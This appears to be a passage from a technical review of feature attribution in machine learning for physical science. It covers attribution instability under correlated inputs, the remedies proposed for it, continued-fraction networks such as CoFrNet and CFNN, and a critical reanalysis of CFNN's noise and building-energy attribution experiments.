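| Artificial, 50 inputs, correlation 0.9 within groups | 0.958 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Breast cancer, 30 inputs | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors, 81 inputs | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California house prices, 8 inputs | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

The gain was largest on the breast cancer data, where 21 pairs of inputs have correlations above 0.9, mostly because radius, perimeter and area measure the same cell nuclei. The gain on the house prices was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit seems to come from averaging rather than from DASH's selection of diverse models. The simpler average did equally well on the artificial data, and an average over the most accurate models beat DASH on the superconductor data, reaching 0.976.

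Another test paired each of seven artificial datasets with each of seven training seeds. The choice of seed accounted for 41% of the variation in the best single model's scores and 16% of the variation in DASH's.

A single model with about 15,000 trees was less stable than the ordinary single model, scoring 0.938 on the artificial data and 0.721 on the superconductor data. Caraker and colleagues see this as strong evidence for first-mover bias. But the large model was also less stable when the inputs were uncorrelated (0.955 against 0.972), and it predicted worse, so the bias cannot explain all of its instability.

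A stable ranking can also attribute importance to the wrong input. In a final check, the outcome was 2x₁ plus noise, and x₂ correlated with x₁ but had no effect. At a correlation of 0.9, x₂ received 6.8% of the attribution from the best single model, 7.4% from the average over seeds and 8.9% from DASH. At 0.95, its share under DASH was 17.3%. Averaging made the attribution less physically accurate, and it added no stability because all the methods produced the same ranking in every run.

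### Averaging, grouping and other remedies

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that instability of this kind is unavoidable if a ranking has to put every input above or below every other. They consider three properties:

- **Faithful:** the ranking follows the order of the model's own scores.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model under consideration.
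- **Complete:** the ranking has no ties.

If two of the models rank the same pair of inputs in opposite orders, no single ranking can be faithful to both without declaring a tie. For example, if one linear model gives x₁ and x₂ weights of (3, 0) and another gives them (0, 3), a faithful ranking puts x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other. A shared ranking must then be unfaithful to one of them or declare a tie. The proof does not assume that the models are opaque, and it covers linear models as well as neural networks. In a survey of 77 public datasets, rankings were unstable in 68%.

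Their estimates of the problem's severity for each type of model are less reliable. A simplified theory predicts that, when two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, boosted trees split on the favoured one 5.3 times as often as on the other. In the researchers' own tests, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. They also state that the lasso keeps exactly one input from any correlated group, but it can keep both of two moderately correlated inputs if each has its own effect.

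The theorem does not apply to a deterministic training method, which always returns the same model for the same data. Ridge regression, for example, would give (1.5, 1.5) every time. This makes the attribution reproducible but provides no evidence that the even split is physically right.

Developers of transparent and black-box models have similar remedies for correlated inputs:

| Remedy | Scores for the two copies at u = 1 | In an additive model | In a black box |
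|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 1.5 each, if the models favour each copy equally often | Average the curves of several models | Average the SHAP values of several models |
| Grouping | 3 for the pair | Add the curves together | Treat the pair as one input in SHAP |
| Sparsity | 3 for one copy, 0 for the other | Penalise the use of more inputs | Remove inputs before training |
| Penalty on dependence between shape functions | 3 for one copy, 0 for the other | Penalise correlated curves | No direct equivalent |

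Attributions can remain faithful after averaging. The average of several additive models is another additive model, and its curves are the averages of theirs. Likewise, if the background is the same, the average of several models' SHAP values is the exact SHAP value for a model that averages their predictions. A scientist could therefore use that combined model and get faithful, more stable attributions. Caraker and colleagues instead leave the original model in use, so DASH's scores may not describe it.

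Grouping is the safest choice for two copies, because the total is 3 in every model. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting inputs as a group when they are important but their individual scores vary greatly between models.

Sparsity makes a model easier to read, but when two inputs are copies of each other, the choice of which to keep is arbitrary. Sparsity can also hide inputs that matter only in rare cases. On the COMPAS data, the greedy EBM's prediction loss was 0.5% higher than the standard EBM's overall, but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. That group had only 31 people, so the figure is uncertain. In a physical dataset, sparsity could similarly remove an input that matters only under extreme conditions.

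Penalising correlation between shape functions has the same effect as sparsity when the inputs are identical, because two nonzero linear terms would be perfectly correlated. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* tested this penalty on two inputs with a correlation of 0.9 and the function

f = min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂.

As the penalty increased, the curves became less correlated but still depended on each other nonlinearly. The paper suggests also penalising nonlinear dependence, but that would not have solved the whole problem, because a purely additive model cannot represent the minimum of two inputs.

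These remedies can make attributions more consistent, but none of them shows which of the correlated inputs acts on the outcome. To find that out, scientists need measurements in which the inputs vary separately, or physical knowledge from elsewhere. Inputs can't always vary separately. In the building data that Wang and colleagues use, for example, they are linked by geometry.

### Using domain knowledge to choose a model

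In *Diverse Explanations From Data-Driven and Domain-Driven Perspectives in the Physical Sciences*, Li, Wang and Barnard (2024) show how much explanations can differ in materials science and chemistry. They first predicted the surface complexity of simulated palladium, gold and platinum nanoparticles. XGBoost, a random forest and an MLP were almost equally accurate, explaining 74–75% of the variance. The two tree-based models ranked the inputs similarly, but the MLP's ranking was notably different. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a method that shuffles each input also ranked the inputs differently for the same MLP, so part of the difference between models could come from the explanation method.

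The second case concerns bulk modulus, a material's resistance to compression. When the researchers scored elements one at a time, iridium and platinum were the most important to an MLP's predictions, which agrees with the known stiffness of those metals. When they scored interactions between pairs of elements, potassium and chlorine became more important. A physical reference that lists single elements would not capture this.

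In the third case, four models predicted whether molecules inhibit the enzyme BACE-1. Their average accuracy ranged from 77% to 82%, but the same molecular fragment counted in favour of inhibition in some models and against it in others. This is less surprising than the nanoparticle result, because the models also disagreed about the two molecules the researchers examined. XGBoost classified both correctly, while the random forest and the MLP got both wrong, so their explanations should differ.

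Li and colleagues suggest that scientists collect a range of accurate models, then use an optimisation algorithm to find those that best match their expectations and domain knowledge. Li and colleagues do not test this procedure in their three cases. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* similarly recommends showing experts several good models rather than one.

With two identical inputs, a physicist who knows that y cannot fall as either input rises can reject the split (5, −2). This is a sensible use of physics, but it still leaves every split from (3, 0) to (0, 3). Once the physicist has used the signs to choose a model, they are no longer independent evidence for it, so some other knowledge has to be held back for testing. For example, the physicist could choose a model by the signs of its effects and then test their sizes against laboratory measurements.

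The knowledge may also be wrong. If x₁ and x₂ are different quantities that happened to move together in the sample, 5x₁ − 2x₂ could be the true law. A scientist who chose models that matched expectations would then discard the correct one. Li and colleagues similarly warn that relying on current scientific understanding can prevent a model from finding new relationships.

### Oh and Jin's argument

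Oh and Jin argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation are not enough to justify a claim about a system's structure, by which they mean its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation. They support this with three cases, in which the model agrees with the world over an increasing range:

1. **A shortcut that fails on new data.** Ordinary testing can expose this error, as it did at new hospitals for the COVID-19 networks.
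2. **A shortcut that works on all available data.** Suppose sick patients always lie in a different position from healthy ones. A model that detects the position and a model that detects the disease then make identical predictions and pass identical tests. Only a sick patient in a healthy patient's position could separate them, and researchers would have to create or seek out such a case.
3. **A model that is right about every possible input.** A scientist whose model also happened to have the right structure would hold a true belief, but only by luck, because a model with a different structure would have passed the same tests.

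The two identical inputs are an example of the second case. The missing patient corresponds to a measurement with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where the three linear models predict 1.5, 3 and 5.

Oh and Jin still allow explanations to suggest hypotheses about how a system might work, if there is outside support such as established theory, similar systems with a known structure, or an experiment.

Their paper is about opaque models, but the argument also applies to transparent ones because it holds even when the explanation is perfectly faithful, and faithfulness is the main thing a transparent model guarantees. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* notes that a post-hoc explanation adds a layer of approximation, but that even a transparent model only approximates the phenomenon.

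Designers can build the right structure into a transparent model, for example by forcing the weight of x₂ to be zero, which leaves (3, 0) as the only solution. Oh and Jin credit any resulting success to the designers' assumption, and add that a constraint guarantees only what it covers. For instance, an architecture that forces a model to calculate temperature before pressure does not determine how it calculates either one.

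This account of where the knowledge comes from is fair, but it does not make constrained models less useful. Physicists often have good independent evidence for a constraint, and the model can then estimate quantities that the constraint does not determine.

The third case threatens SHAP less than Oh and Jin's argument suggests. SHAP values and gradients depend only on how a model's output varies with its inputs. If a model agrees with the true law at every possible combination of inputs, including combinations that never occur, its gradients match those of the law, and so do its SHAP values if the background is the same, even if its internal calculations differ. A ranking of inputs by SHAP or by gradient would then be correct by its own definition, although claims about those calculations or about how the inputs affect each other could still be wrong.

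Built-in attributions are more vulnerable to this case because many of them depend on how a model arranges its calculation. For example, the main effects in an additive model with pair terms depend on how the model separates them from the pair terms. But in a purely additive model whose inputs can vary independently, each input's curve is unique up to an added constant.

Scientists can also make some claims about the world without knowing a system's structure. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a linear model that predicts students' mathematics grades from their Portuguese grades. Each extra point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 more points in mathematics (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91). If the model's assumptions hold, this is a finding about students, but it does not show that better Portuguese causes better mathematics.

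Freiesleben and colleagues argue that researchers can also learn such associations from black boxes, by analysing the behaviour of the whole model instead of its separate parts, provided they use realistic combinations of inputs. For the two identical inputs, all three linear models then give an expected outcome of 3 when x₁ is 1. They differ only in what they predict if x₁ changes while x₂ stays the same. This position is compatible with Oh and Jin's, because they exclude purely predictive regularities from what they call structure. An accurate model, whether interpretable or black-box, can support a claim that an input predicts an outcome, but a claim about the effect of changing that input needs further assumptions or an experiment.

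## Continued-fraction networks and the attributions read from them

Continued-fraction networks make each prediction with nested fractions of weighted sums. The formula is explicit, but most versions mix all the inputs at every level, so a user cannot plot one curve per input and has to derive attributions from the formula with calculus. Puri and colleagues presented one such network, CoFrNet, at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021, and a preprint followed in 2025. Wang and colleagues published CFNN, which develops the same idea, in March 2026.

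### How CoFrNet makes a prediction

CoFrNet's basic unit is a "ladder":

f(x) = a₀ + 1/(a₁ + 1/(a₂ + … + 1/a_d)), with aₖ = wₖ·x.

Here d is the depth of the ladder, and each aₖ is a weighted sum of the inputs, usually with a constant added. The network starts at the bottom with a_d, takes its reciprocal, adds the sum from the level above, and repeats these steps until it has added a₀. Each level uses the original inputs, so with eight inputs, a level needs only eight weights and a constant.

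The output is a weighted sum of ladders, and Puri and colleagues describe three variants:

- CoFrNet-F, the full version, gives every ladder all the inputs.
- CoFrNet-D gives each ladder a single input. It is therefore an additive model, and each ladder is a shape function.
- CoFrNet-DL combines single-input ladders with full ladders of depth two, three and so on, which can represent interactions among more and more inputs.

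For real data, the researchers report results for CoFrNet-DL, which performed best of the three, and for CoFrNet-D, which is the easiest to read. The table shows the share of test cases that each model classified correctly:

| Data | CoFrNet-D | CoFrNet-DL | Standard additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform (artificial signals) | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Gamma-ray telescope | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
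| Credit card default | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

A standard additive model nearly matched CoFrNet-DL on all three datasets, so a lack of feature interactions does not explain CoFrNet-D's low accuracy. Its single-input ladders probably fit each feature's curve badly or are hard to train.

CoFrNet-DL is more accurate but harder to interpret. Its full ladders can also represent effects of single inputs, so the curve from an input's own ladder may show only part of that input's effect. For example, if the true law is 2x₁ + x₁x₂, the ladder for x₁ could supply x₁ and a full ladder could supply the remaining x₁ + x₁x₂. Functional ANOVA resolves the same ambiguity in additive models with pair terms, but Puri and colleagues do not use such a rule for CoFrNet-DL.

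They also prove that a sum of enough ladders can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. This flexibility helps prediction, but it means the architecture does not rule out physically wrong functions.

### Denominators near zero

A ladder's output grows without limit as one of its denominators approaches zero. Puri and colleagues prevent this by replacing each reciprocal 1/z with

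sgn(z) / max(|z|, ε),

where sgn(z) is the sign of z and ε is a small positive number, 0.1 in their experiments. No reciprocal can then exceed 10 in size. Between −0.1 and 0.1 it is constant on either side of zero, where it jumps from −10 to 10.

This change can make an attribution unfaithful if the user calculates it from the original formula. At z = 0.05, for example, the slope of 1/z is −400, but the slope of the modified function is zero. The change can also make the model physically wrong. If a force varies as 1/z, the network has no sensitivity to z where the force changes fastest.

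Dhurandhar, Chenthamarakshan and colleagues (2026) handle small denominators differently in *CoFrGeNet*, which uses ladders inside language models. They rewrite each ladder as a single fraction and limit only its final denominator, which they expect to preserve more flexibility than limiting every division.

Pal, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-CoFrGeNet*, found that training was sensitive to the choice of ε. A value of 0.01 made the training of one language model slower and less stable, while a larger value restricts the outputs a ladder can produce. They remove the limit altogether by changing the plus signs inside the fraction to minus signs and defining each term as

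aₖ = ρₖ + softplus(wₖ·x) + 0.001.

Softplus is a smooth, always positive function, and ρₖ is 1 for the first and last terms of the denominator and 2 for those between. With these values, no denominator can reach zero, but the terms are always positive and no longer linear in the inputs. Puri and colleagues had considered forcing denominators to be positive but thought it could be too restrictive. Pal and colleagues accept the restriction to keep training stable, and do not aim to make the network easier to interpret.

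### Attributions from the gradient

Puri and colleagues offer two ways to read attributions from a full ladder. The first uses continuants, which are polynomials that turn a nested fraction into an ordinary one. For a ladder of depth two,

a₀ + 1/(a₁ + 1/a₂) = a₀ + a₂/(a₁a₂ + 1).

The continuants here are K₀ = 1, K₁ = a₂ and K₂ = a₁a₂ + 1. To get each new continuant, the algorithm multiplies the last one by the next term up the ladder and adds the one before it. The gradient of the whole ladder with respect to input j is then

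∂f/∂xⱼ = Σ (−1)ᵏ [ K_{d−k}(aₖ₊₁, …, a_d) / K_d(a₁, …, a_d) ]² wⱼₖ,

where the sum runs over the levels k = 0 to d, and wⱼₖ is the weight of input j at level k. The squared ratio is never negative, so the direction of each weight's effect alternates from level to level. Raising a₀ raises the output, raising a₁ lowers it, and so on.

Take a ladder of depth one, f = a₀ + 1/a₁, with weights (1, 0) for a₀ and (1, 2) for a₁ and no constants. At x = (1, 1), a₀ is 1 and a₁ is 3, so the output is 1.333. The gradient is

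(1, 0) − (1/3)² × (1, 2) = (0.889, −0.222).

A small increase in x₁ therefore raises the output by 0.889 times as much, and a small increase in x₂ lowers it by 0.222 times as much. These numbers are sensitivities and do not divide the prediction between the inputs. Multiplying each by its input, which is 1 in both cases, and adding the results gives 0.667, only half the output. The sum falls short because scaling up both inputs raises a₀ but lowers the reciprocal 1/a₁, so gradient times input gives 1 − 0.333 instead of 1 + 0.333.

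Dividing the prediction between the inputs requires a baseline. A baseline of zero would make a₁ zero and the ladder undefined. With a baseline of (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 1.167, the Shapley values are 0.383 for x₁ and −0.217 for x₂, which sum to 0.167, the difference between the prediction and the baseline output. The signs match those of the gradient, but x₁ is less than twice as important as x₂, compared with four times as important under the gradient.

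The continuant formula gives CoFrNet-F users a convenient way to calculate attributions, and it is exact for an unmodified ladder. But standard software can also calculate the exact gradient of an MLP, so the same kind of attribution is available for black-box models. If CoFrNet's gradients agreed better with physics than an MLP's, it would be because CoFrNet had learned a better function.

Dhurandhar and colleagues use continuants mainly for speed. A ladder calculated this way needs one division instead of one per level. In one of their language models, this cut the time per sample from about 5,900 microseconds to 630.

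### Interactions from a power series

IBM's toolkit *AI Explainability 360 v0.3.0* lists CoFrNet under "global direct explanations". A gradient describes only one case, so for a full ladder this label depends on Puri and colleagues' second method, which expands the ladder as a power series around zero. The coefficient of x₁ is then the attribution of x₁, and the coefficient of x₁x₂ is the attribution of the interaction between x₁ and x₂. For a network with several ladders, the user adds up their series, weighted by ladder. Puri and colleagues recommend symbolic software such as Mathematica for all but the shallowest ladders.

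The ladder in the example above has no power series, because it is undefined at zero. Adding a constant of 1 to a₁ solves this:

x₁ + 1/(1 + x₁ + 2x₂) = 1 − 2x₂ + x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + 4x₂² − …

The series shows an interaction that the gradient at a single point would not show separately. But x₁ gets a first-order attribution of zero, because its effects through a₀ and a₁ cancel near zero. At (1, 1) they no longer cancel, and the gradient is (0.938, −0.125), so x₁ is much more influential there than the other input.

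The series and the gradient disagree because the series describes the model near zero, while the gradient describes it at a different point. This series converges only where x₁ + 2x₂ is between −1 and 1. At (1, 1), the terms shown above sum to 8, but the output is 1.25. The coefficients are therefore global only in that they don't refer to a particular case, and they may describe the model badly away from zero.

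The units or scaling of the inputs can also change the attributions. If the inputs are standardised, zero is the mean of each input, and the series describes the model near typical data. If one input is a temperature in kelvin, zero is far outside almost any dataset.

### Recovering known formulas

Puri and colleagues tested both methods on functions with known formulas. They sampled 300 points from each function and trained a single full ladder on them. For polynomials, the depth of the ladder equalled the degree of the polynomial. They show the recovered formulas for two functions:

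| Function | Formula | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Matyas | 0.26(x² + y²) − 0.48xy | 7.31% |
| Rosenbrock | (1 − x)² + 100(y − x²)² | 13.08% |

The errors are percentages of the range of the sampled function values. For the Matyas function, the power series recovered the second-order coefficients accurately, including the interaction between x and y. The constant and linear terms, which should be zero, were very small. For the Rosenbrock function, the researchers report that the series approximated the overall shape and the first-order attributions. They suggest that the higher-order terms were more accurate for Matyas because the ladder fitted that function more closely.

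The Matyas result shows that a full ladder can reveal a correct interaction. The first-order attributions are less informative. The Matyas function has no linear terms, so the correct first-order attribution is zero for both inputs, even though the inputs completely determine the output. In the Rosenbrock function, the first-order attribution for y is also zero, despite the term 100y².

Puri and colleagues also note that the two methods gave consistent attributions. This is weak evidence, because the gradient at zero always equals the linear coefficients of the power series. Agreement at zero would confirm the arithmetic but not the learned function.

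An error of 13% is also larger than it may seem for a function as steep as Rosenbrock's. On the square from −2 to 2, for example, the function ranges from 0 to 3,609, so an average error of 13% of that range would be about 470. That is more than the function's value over most of the square.

The researchers fitted ten functions, and Matyas had the smallest error. The errors for the eight functions not in the table ranged from 9.9% to 36.3%. The largest of these was for the Three Hump Camel function, a polynomial of degree six whose only interaction is an xy term. The recovery of Matyas may therefore not extend to more complicated formulas, and all ten functions have only two inputs.

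### Plausible attributions on real data

Puri and colleagues judged the attributions on real data by whether they made sense, and did not score them. In the credit card data, the most important input to CoFrNet-DL was the bill statement for April 2005. They find this reasonable because people who have not repaid an earlier balance are more likely to default. For photographs, they note that the gradients highlighted the wings of aeroplanes and the faces of animals. For a dataset of insincere questions from Quora, the top words were "some", "people" and "best", and they suggest that "some" and "people" together could indicate sarcasm.

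Explanations like these are easy to find after seeing the results, and a different set of words might have seemed equally sensible. The paper also plots the leading inputs for the gamma-ray telescope, but does not compare them with the physics of the particle showers it detects.

The Waveform data would have allowed a stricter test, because the last 19 inputs in the standard 40-input version are random noise. Puri and colleagues list X7, X11 and X33 as the three most important inputs. If they kept the original column order, X33 is a noise input, so CoFrNet-DL gave a high rank to an input with no relation to the outcome. The model still classified 87% of the test cases correctly.

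### Projected polynomials in CFNN

Wang and colleagues make each level of the fraction more flexible. The basic CFNN has the form

f(x) = a₀(x) + b₀(x)/(a₁(x) + b₁(x)/(a₂(x) + …)).

The numerators bᵢ are now learned functions, whereas CoFrNet fixes them at 1. To calculate each aᵢ or bᵢ, the network first projects the inputs onto a single number, z = w·x + c. It then applies a polynomial to that number:

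α₀ + α₁z + α₂z² + … + α_p zᵖ.

Projecting the inputs first keeps the network small, because a polynomial in all the inputs would need a coefficient for every combination. Even so, with eight inputs and degree-4 polynomials, a level with both a numerator and a denominator term has 28 parameters, compared with nine per level in CoFrNet.

The individual parameters are also harder to interpret. Multiplying b₀, a₁ and b₁ by the same constant changes all three functions but leaves every prediction the same. A CFNN allows one such rescaling per level, and CoFrNet only one per ladder. Gradients and SHAP values avoid this problem because they depend only on the model's overall function.

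Training rewards accurate predictions, not physical relevance. If two inputs are nearly identical, many different projections fit the data about equally well. This casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' claim that the projections force the network to find the most physically relevant combinations of inputs.

The basic CFNN was hard to train. Its training error sometimes jumped to around 10⁷. Its test error was lowest at a depth of about four and rose sharply at six, although the paper's theoretical error bound shrinks as depth and polynomial degree increase. The gradient contains the product of the inverse squares of the denominators at every level, so a few small denominators can make it very large. Wang and colleagues developed three variants to solve this problem.

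### Boost, mixture-of-experts and Hybrid

CFNN-Boost sums several shallow CFNNs, trained one at a time so that each new one fits the errors left by those before it. Unlike an EBM's single-input trees, each CFNN can use all the inputs, so the sum has no separate curve for each input. A reader could in principle expand every CFNN as a power series and add the coefficients, as for CoFrNet. The series would still describe the model only near zero, and would not exist if a CFNN had a zero denominator there.

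CFNN-MoE is a mixture of experts, in which several small networks each specialise in one region of the input space. A gating function gives each expert k a weight based on

g_k(x) = exp[ −(x − μ_k)ᵀ Λ_k (x − μ_k) / (2σ_k² + ε) ],

where μ_k is the centre of the expert's region, σ_k is its width, and the diagonal matrix Λ_k controls how much each input counts towards the distance from the centre. During training, the algorithm adds experts where errors are largest and removes any that do not improve accuracy on validation data.

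The gate shows where each expert is active and which inputs define its region. But an input can change the experts' outputs as well as their weights, so an importance score based on the gate alone would be incomplete. The experts are also less transparent than CoFrNet's ladders because they transform the inputs nonlinearly before applying the polynomials. The design keeps only the deepest denominator safely positive, so an expert with three or more levels could still divide by a number close to zero.

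CFNN-Hybrid replaces the nested fraction with a linear function plus a sum of separate fractions, called rational units:

y = w·x + b + Σ Pᵢ(x) / (Qᵢ(x)² + γ).

Pᵢ and Qᵢ are polynomials, and Wang and colleagues set γ to 1. The denominator is then always at least 1, so the model never divides by zero. They also state that the slope of each unit is bounded everywhere, but this requires a limit on the numerator. For example, if P = x² and Q = 0, the unit is x², and its slope grows without limit. The slope of a trained model does stay finite over a bounded range of data.

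The weights in the linear part of CFNN-Hybrid need not show the full linear effect of an input, even though that part looks easy to interpret. For example, the model can represent 2x as 3x in the linear part and −x in a rational unit. A reader would have to combine all the units to find the total effect, and could then use the gradient or a power series, as with CoFrNet.

The safe denominator also prevents the model from representing a true singularity, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a single unit approximates the physical law 1/x as 100x/(100x² + 1). At x = 1 the unit gives 0.99, close to the correct value of 1. At x = 0.1 it reaches its maximum of 5, half the correct value, and for smaller positive x it falls towards zero while the true value keeps rising. An attribution could therefore describe the unit perfectly and still have the wrong sign for positive x below 0.1. More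 units could move the error closer to x = 0 but could not reproduce the singularity.

### Why Wang and colleagues call CFNN a grey box

Wang and colleagues use "grey-box" for a model between a flexible black box and a transparent white box. They emphasise that CFNN has an explicit mathematical structure and that users can balance precision against size by choosing the depth and polynomial degree.

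The term is reasonable, although an MLP is also an explicit formula. CFNN's advantage is that it can often be smaller and its fractions may resemble the form of some physical laws. But the models Wang and colleagues compare in their function-fitting tests have about 200 parameters, which is few for a neural network but too many for a person to follow. Unlike CoFrNet-D, none of the CFNN variants has a shape function for each input.

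Wang and colleagues calculate SHAP values for all the models in their attribution tests, including the weak MLP baselines, rather than deriving CFNN's attributions from its formula. Because SHAP needs only a model's outputs, they could have run the same tests without seeing the formula. Apart from numerical error in SHAP, any advantage in CFNN's attribution scores must therefore come from the function it learned, not from the formula being readable.

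## The continued-fraction tests on noisy data and building energy

Wang and colleagues support their claim of physically consistent attributions with two experiments, one on artificial data with added nuisance inputs and the other on simulated buildings. Both experiments apply SHAP to every model, so they compare model architectures rather than comparing built-in attributions with post-hoc ones.

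### The noise test

The artificial data come from a known formula:

y = sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) + x₃x₄ + ε.

The four signal inputs are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, and ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Wang and colleagues add seven nuisance inputs, which makes eleven inputs in all:

- four random inputs with no relation to the outcome
- two redundant inputs, each a linear combination of the signal inputs plus a little noise
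- one deceptive input, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome in the training data and none in the test data

They give this list for their accuracy test, which uses 5,000 samples, one random seed and at most 50 passes through the training data (100 for CFNN-Boost, spread over five stages). They don't say explicitly that the attribution scores come from the same set-up, although the scores cover the same five models.

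| Model | Test R² | Mean squared error | Noise-to-signal ratio | Signals in the top five | Mean rank of the signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.667 | 0.3037 | 0.474 | 2 of 4 | 6.2 |
| CFNN | 0.990 | 0.0087 | 0.019 | 4 of 4 | 2.5 |
| CFNN-Boost | 0.921 | 0.0296 | 0.071 | 4 of 4 | 2.8 |
| CFNN-MoE | 0.982 | 0.0164 | 0.067 | 4 of 4 | 3.2 |
| CFNN-Hybrid | 0.995 | 0.0048 | 0.010 | 4 of 4 | 3.0 |

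The "47-fold improvement in noise robustness" in the paper's abstract comes from the MLP's noise-to-signal ratio, which is 47 times CFNN-Hybrid's. Nuisance inputs received 32% of the MLP's total attribution and 1% of CFNN-Hybrid's. They would receive 64% if attribution were spread evenly over all eleven inputs.

CFNN-Hybrid's scores are hard to reconcile. If all four signals are in the top five and their mean rank is 3.0, they must rank 1st, 2nd, 4th and 5th, with a nuisance input in 3rd place. But the nuisance inputs together received only 1% as much attribution as the signals, so the signals in 4th and 5th place can have received at most 1% each. Exact interventional SHAP would give every signal at least 20% of the total for the true formula, and a model that explains 99.5% of the variance must be close to that formula. CFNN-MoE's scores have the same problem. Each model's scores may come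 from different runs, or one of them may be wrong. The basic CFNN does not have this problem, and its mean rank of 2.5 is the best possible.

### Better attributions from a better fit

The five models rank in the same order on the noise-to-signal ratio as on prediction error. The MLP's error is 63 times CFNN-Hybrid's, a larger gap than the one between their noise-to-signal ratios. Five models are too few to prove that fit determines attribution, but the matching order leaves little of the difference in attribution to be explained by transparency.

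The deceptive input might cause poor fit and poor attribution together. A network that has learned the formula gains almost nothing from this input, but a partly trained network can reduce its training error quickly by relying on it. That network then loses accuracy on the test data, where the correlation disappears. Wang and colleagues could check this explanation by reporting the attribution of each type of nuisance input separately.

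Their own search over model sizes shows that a better MLP was available. They varied the share of uninformative inputs from 20% to 90% and recorded the smallest model of each type that reached a mean squared error below 0.01:

| Share of uninformative inputs | MLP parameters | CFNN parameters | CFNN-Hybrid parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800 | 50 | 50 |
| 40% | 800 | 50 | 100 |
| 60% | 1,200 | 100 | 50 |
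| 80% | 800 | 200 | 50 |
| 90% | 800 | 100 | 400 |

The continued-fraction networks needed far fewer parameters, which is an advantage. But MLPs reached the threshold at every noise level, while the MLP in the accuracy table has an error of 0.30, at least 30 times higher than theirs. An MLP that had learned the formula would be the natural model to compare with CFNN-Hybrid, but the paper gives no attribution scores for one.

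The noise-to-signal ratio also counts all attribution to the two redundant inputs as noise, even when the model is relying on the right physical quantity. In the simplest case, a redundant input would be x₁ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a model that used it in place of x₁ would add only about 0.0014 to its mean squared error.

### The building-energy test

The second experiment uses the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Energy Efficiency* (2012), a dataset of 768 buildings that Tsanas and Xifara simulated in Ecotect. Each building has eight inputs. Five describe its shape (relative compactness, surface area, wall area, roof area and overall height), and the other three are its orientation, glazing area and glazing distribution. The outputs are the building's heating load and cooling load.

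Wang and colleagues predict one of the two loads but don't name it. Their errors and R² values imply a test-set variance of about 104, which is closer to the heating load's variance in the full dataset (about 102) than to the cooling load's (about 90). They rank the inputs by average SHAP value and compare each ranking with one based on thermodynamics.

| Model | Test R² | Mean squared error | Spearman ρ | Pairs in the right order | Top-3 recovery |
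|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | −2.94 | 411.60 | 0.617 | 21 of 28 | 1 of 3 |
| CFNN | 0.41 | 61.64 | 0.540 | 18 of 28 | 1 of 3 |
| CFNN-Boost | 0.39 | 64.01 | 0.694 | 20 of 28 | 2 of 3 |
| CFNN-MoE | 0.48 | 81.16 | – | – | – |
| CFNN-Hybrid | 0.93 | 7.13 | 0.309 | 17 of 28 | 1 of 3 |

CFNN-Boost has the highest rank correlation and the best top-3 recovery, the two scores Wang and colleagues emphasise. The MLP puts the most pairs in the right order, as they acknowledge, even though its predictions are much worse than always predicting the average load. CFNN-Hybrid predicts best by a wide margin but has the lowest rank correlation and the worst top-3 recovery.

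The relation between fit and attribution is therefore the opposite of what the noise test would suggest. If the reference ranking were sound, an accurate model should match it better than one that failed to learn the data.

CFNN-MoE has no attribution scores. Its squared error and R² are both higher than the basic CFNN's, which is impossible on a single set of test buildings. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks have no attribution scores in either experiment, although they had the lowest errors on all four functions in the paper's main function-fitting test. Their scores could have shown whether an accurate network without continued fractions also gives good attributions.

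### A reference with three levels

Wang and colleagues never list the reference ranking in full. In a figure, they label each input as having high, medium or low importance, and the reported correlations suggest that the reference has only these three levels. No strict ranking of eight inputs can produce the four values. But if two inputs tie at the top, four in the middle and two at the bottom, then

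ρ = 0.0772 × (sum of the low inputs' ranks − sum of the high inputs' ranks).

Differences of 9, 8, 7 and 4 give scores of 0.694, 0.617, 0.540 and 0.309, which match those of all four models. The largest possible difference is 12, so even a perfect attribution would score only 0.93.

CFNN-Boost therefore leads the MLP by 9 to 8, the smallest possible margin. Swapping two neighbouring inputs from different levels in the MLP's ranking would close the gap. A random ranking would do at least as well as CFNN-Boost 3.8% of the time and at least as well as the MLP 7.1% of the time. CFNN-Boost is also the best of three continued-fraction models, and the best of three is more likely than a single model to score this well by chance.

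The three levels also explain how the MLP can lead on pairs while trailing on correlation. Of the 28 pairs, 20 contain inputs from different levels. The correlations imply that CFNN-Boost ordered 17 of these correctly and the MLP 16. The MLP's overall lead of 21 to 20 must come from the eight pairs within a level, where it got five right and CFNN-Boost three. The researchers must have used some finer ordering for those pairs, but they don't explain it. Top-3 recovery has a similar gap, because a reference with two inputs at the top doesn't determine which input is third.

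The paper describes reporting averages and standard deviations over ten random splits of the data, with significance tests, but it gives no standard deviations or significance tests for this experiment. Each correlation also exactly matches a value that a single ranking can produce, and an average over ten different rankings would rarely do so. The scores therefore probably come from one ranking per model, and readers can't tell how much a new split would change them.

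### The geometry of the buildings

A more basic problem is that the five shape inputs are not separate physical quantities in this dataset. Every building has the same volume, 771.75 m³. *Building Heating and Cooling Load Prediction Using Ensemble Machine Learning Model* gives the two formulas that connect the inputs:

surface area = wall area + 2 × floor area

relative compactness = 6 × volume^(2/3) / surface area.

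Floor area equals roof area here, so any two of surface, wall and roof area determine the third. Because the volume is constant, the second formula reduces to 504.8 divided by the surface area, so compactness adds no information to surface area.

Height is also redundant, because roof area determines it. According to *Towards Efficient Building Designing*, each building consists of 18 equal elements. Dividing the volume by 18 gives a cube with sides of 3.5 m, and the buildings are either 3.5 m or 7 m high. A one-storey building has all 18 cubes on the ground, so its roof is 220.5 m², while a two-storey building has a smaller roof.

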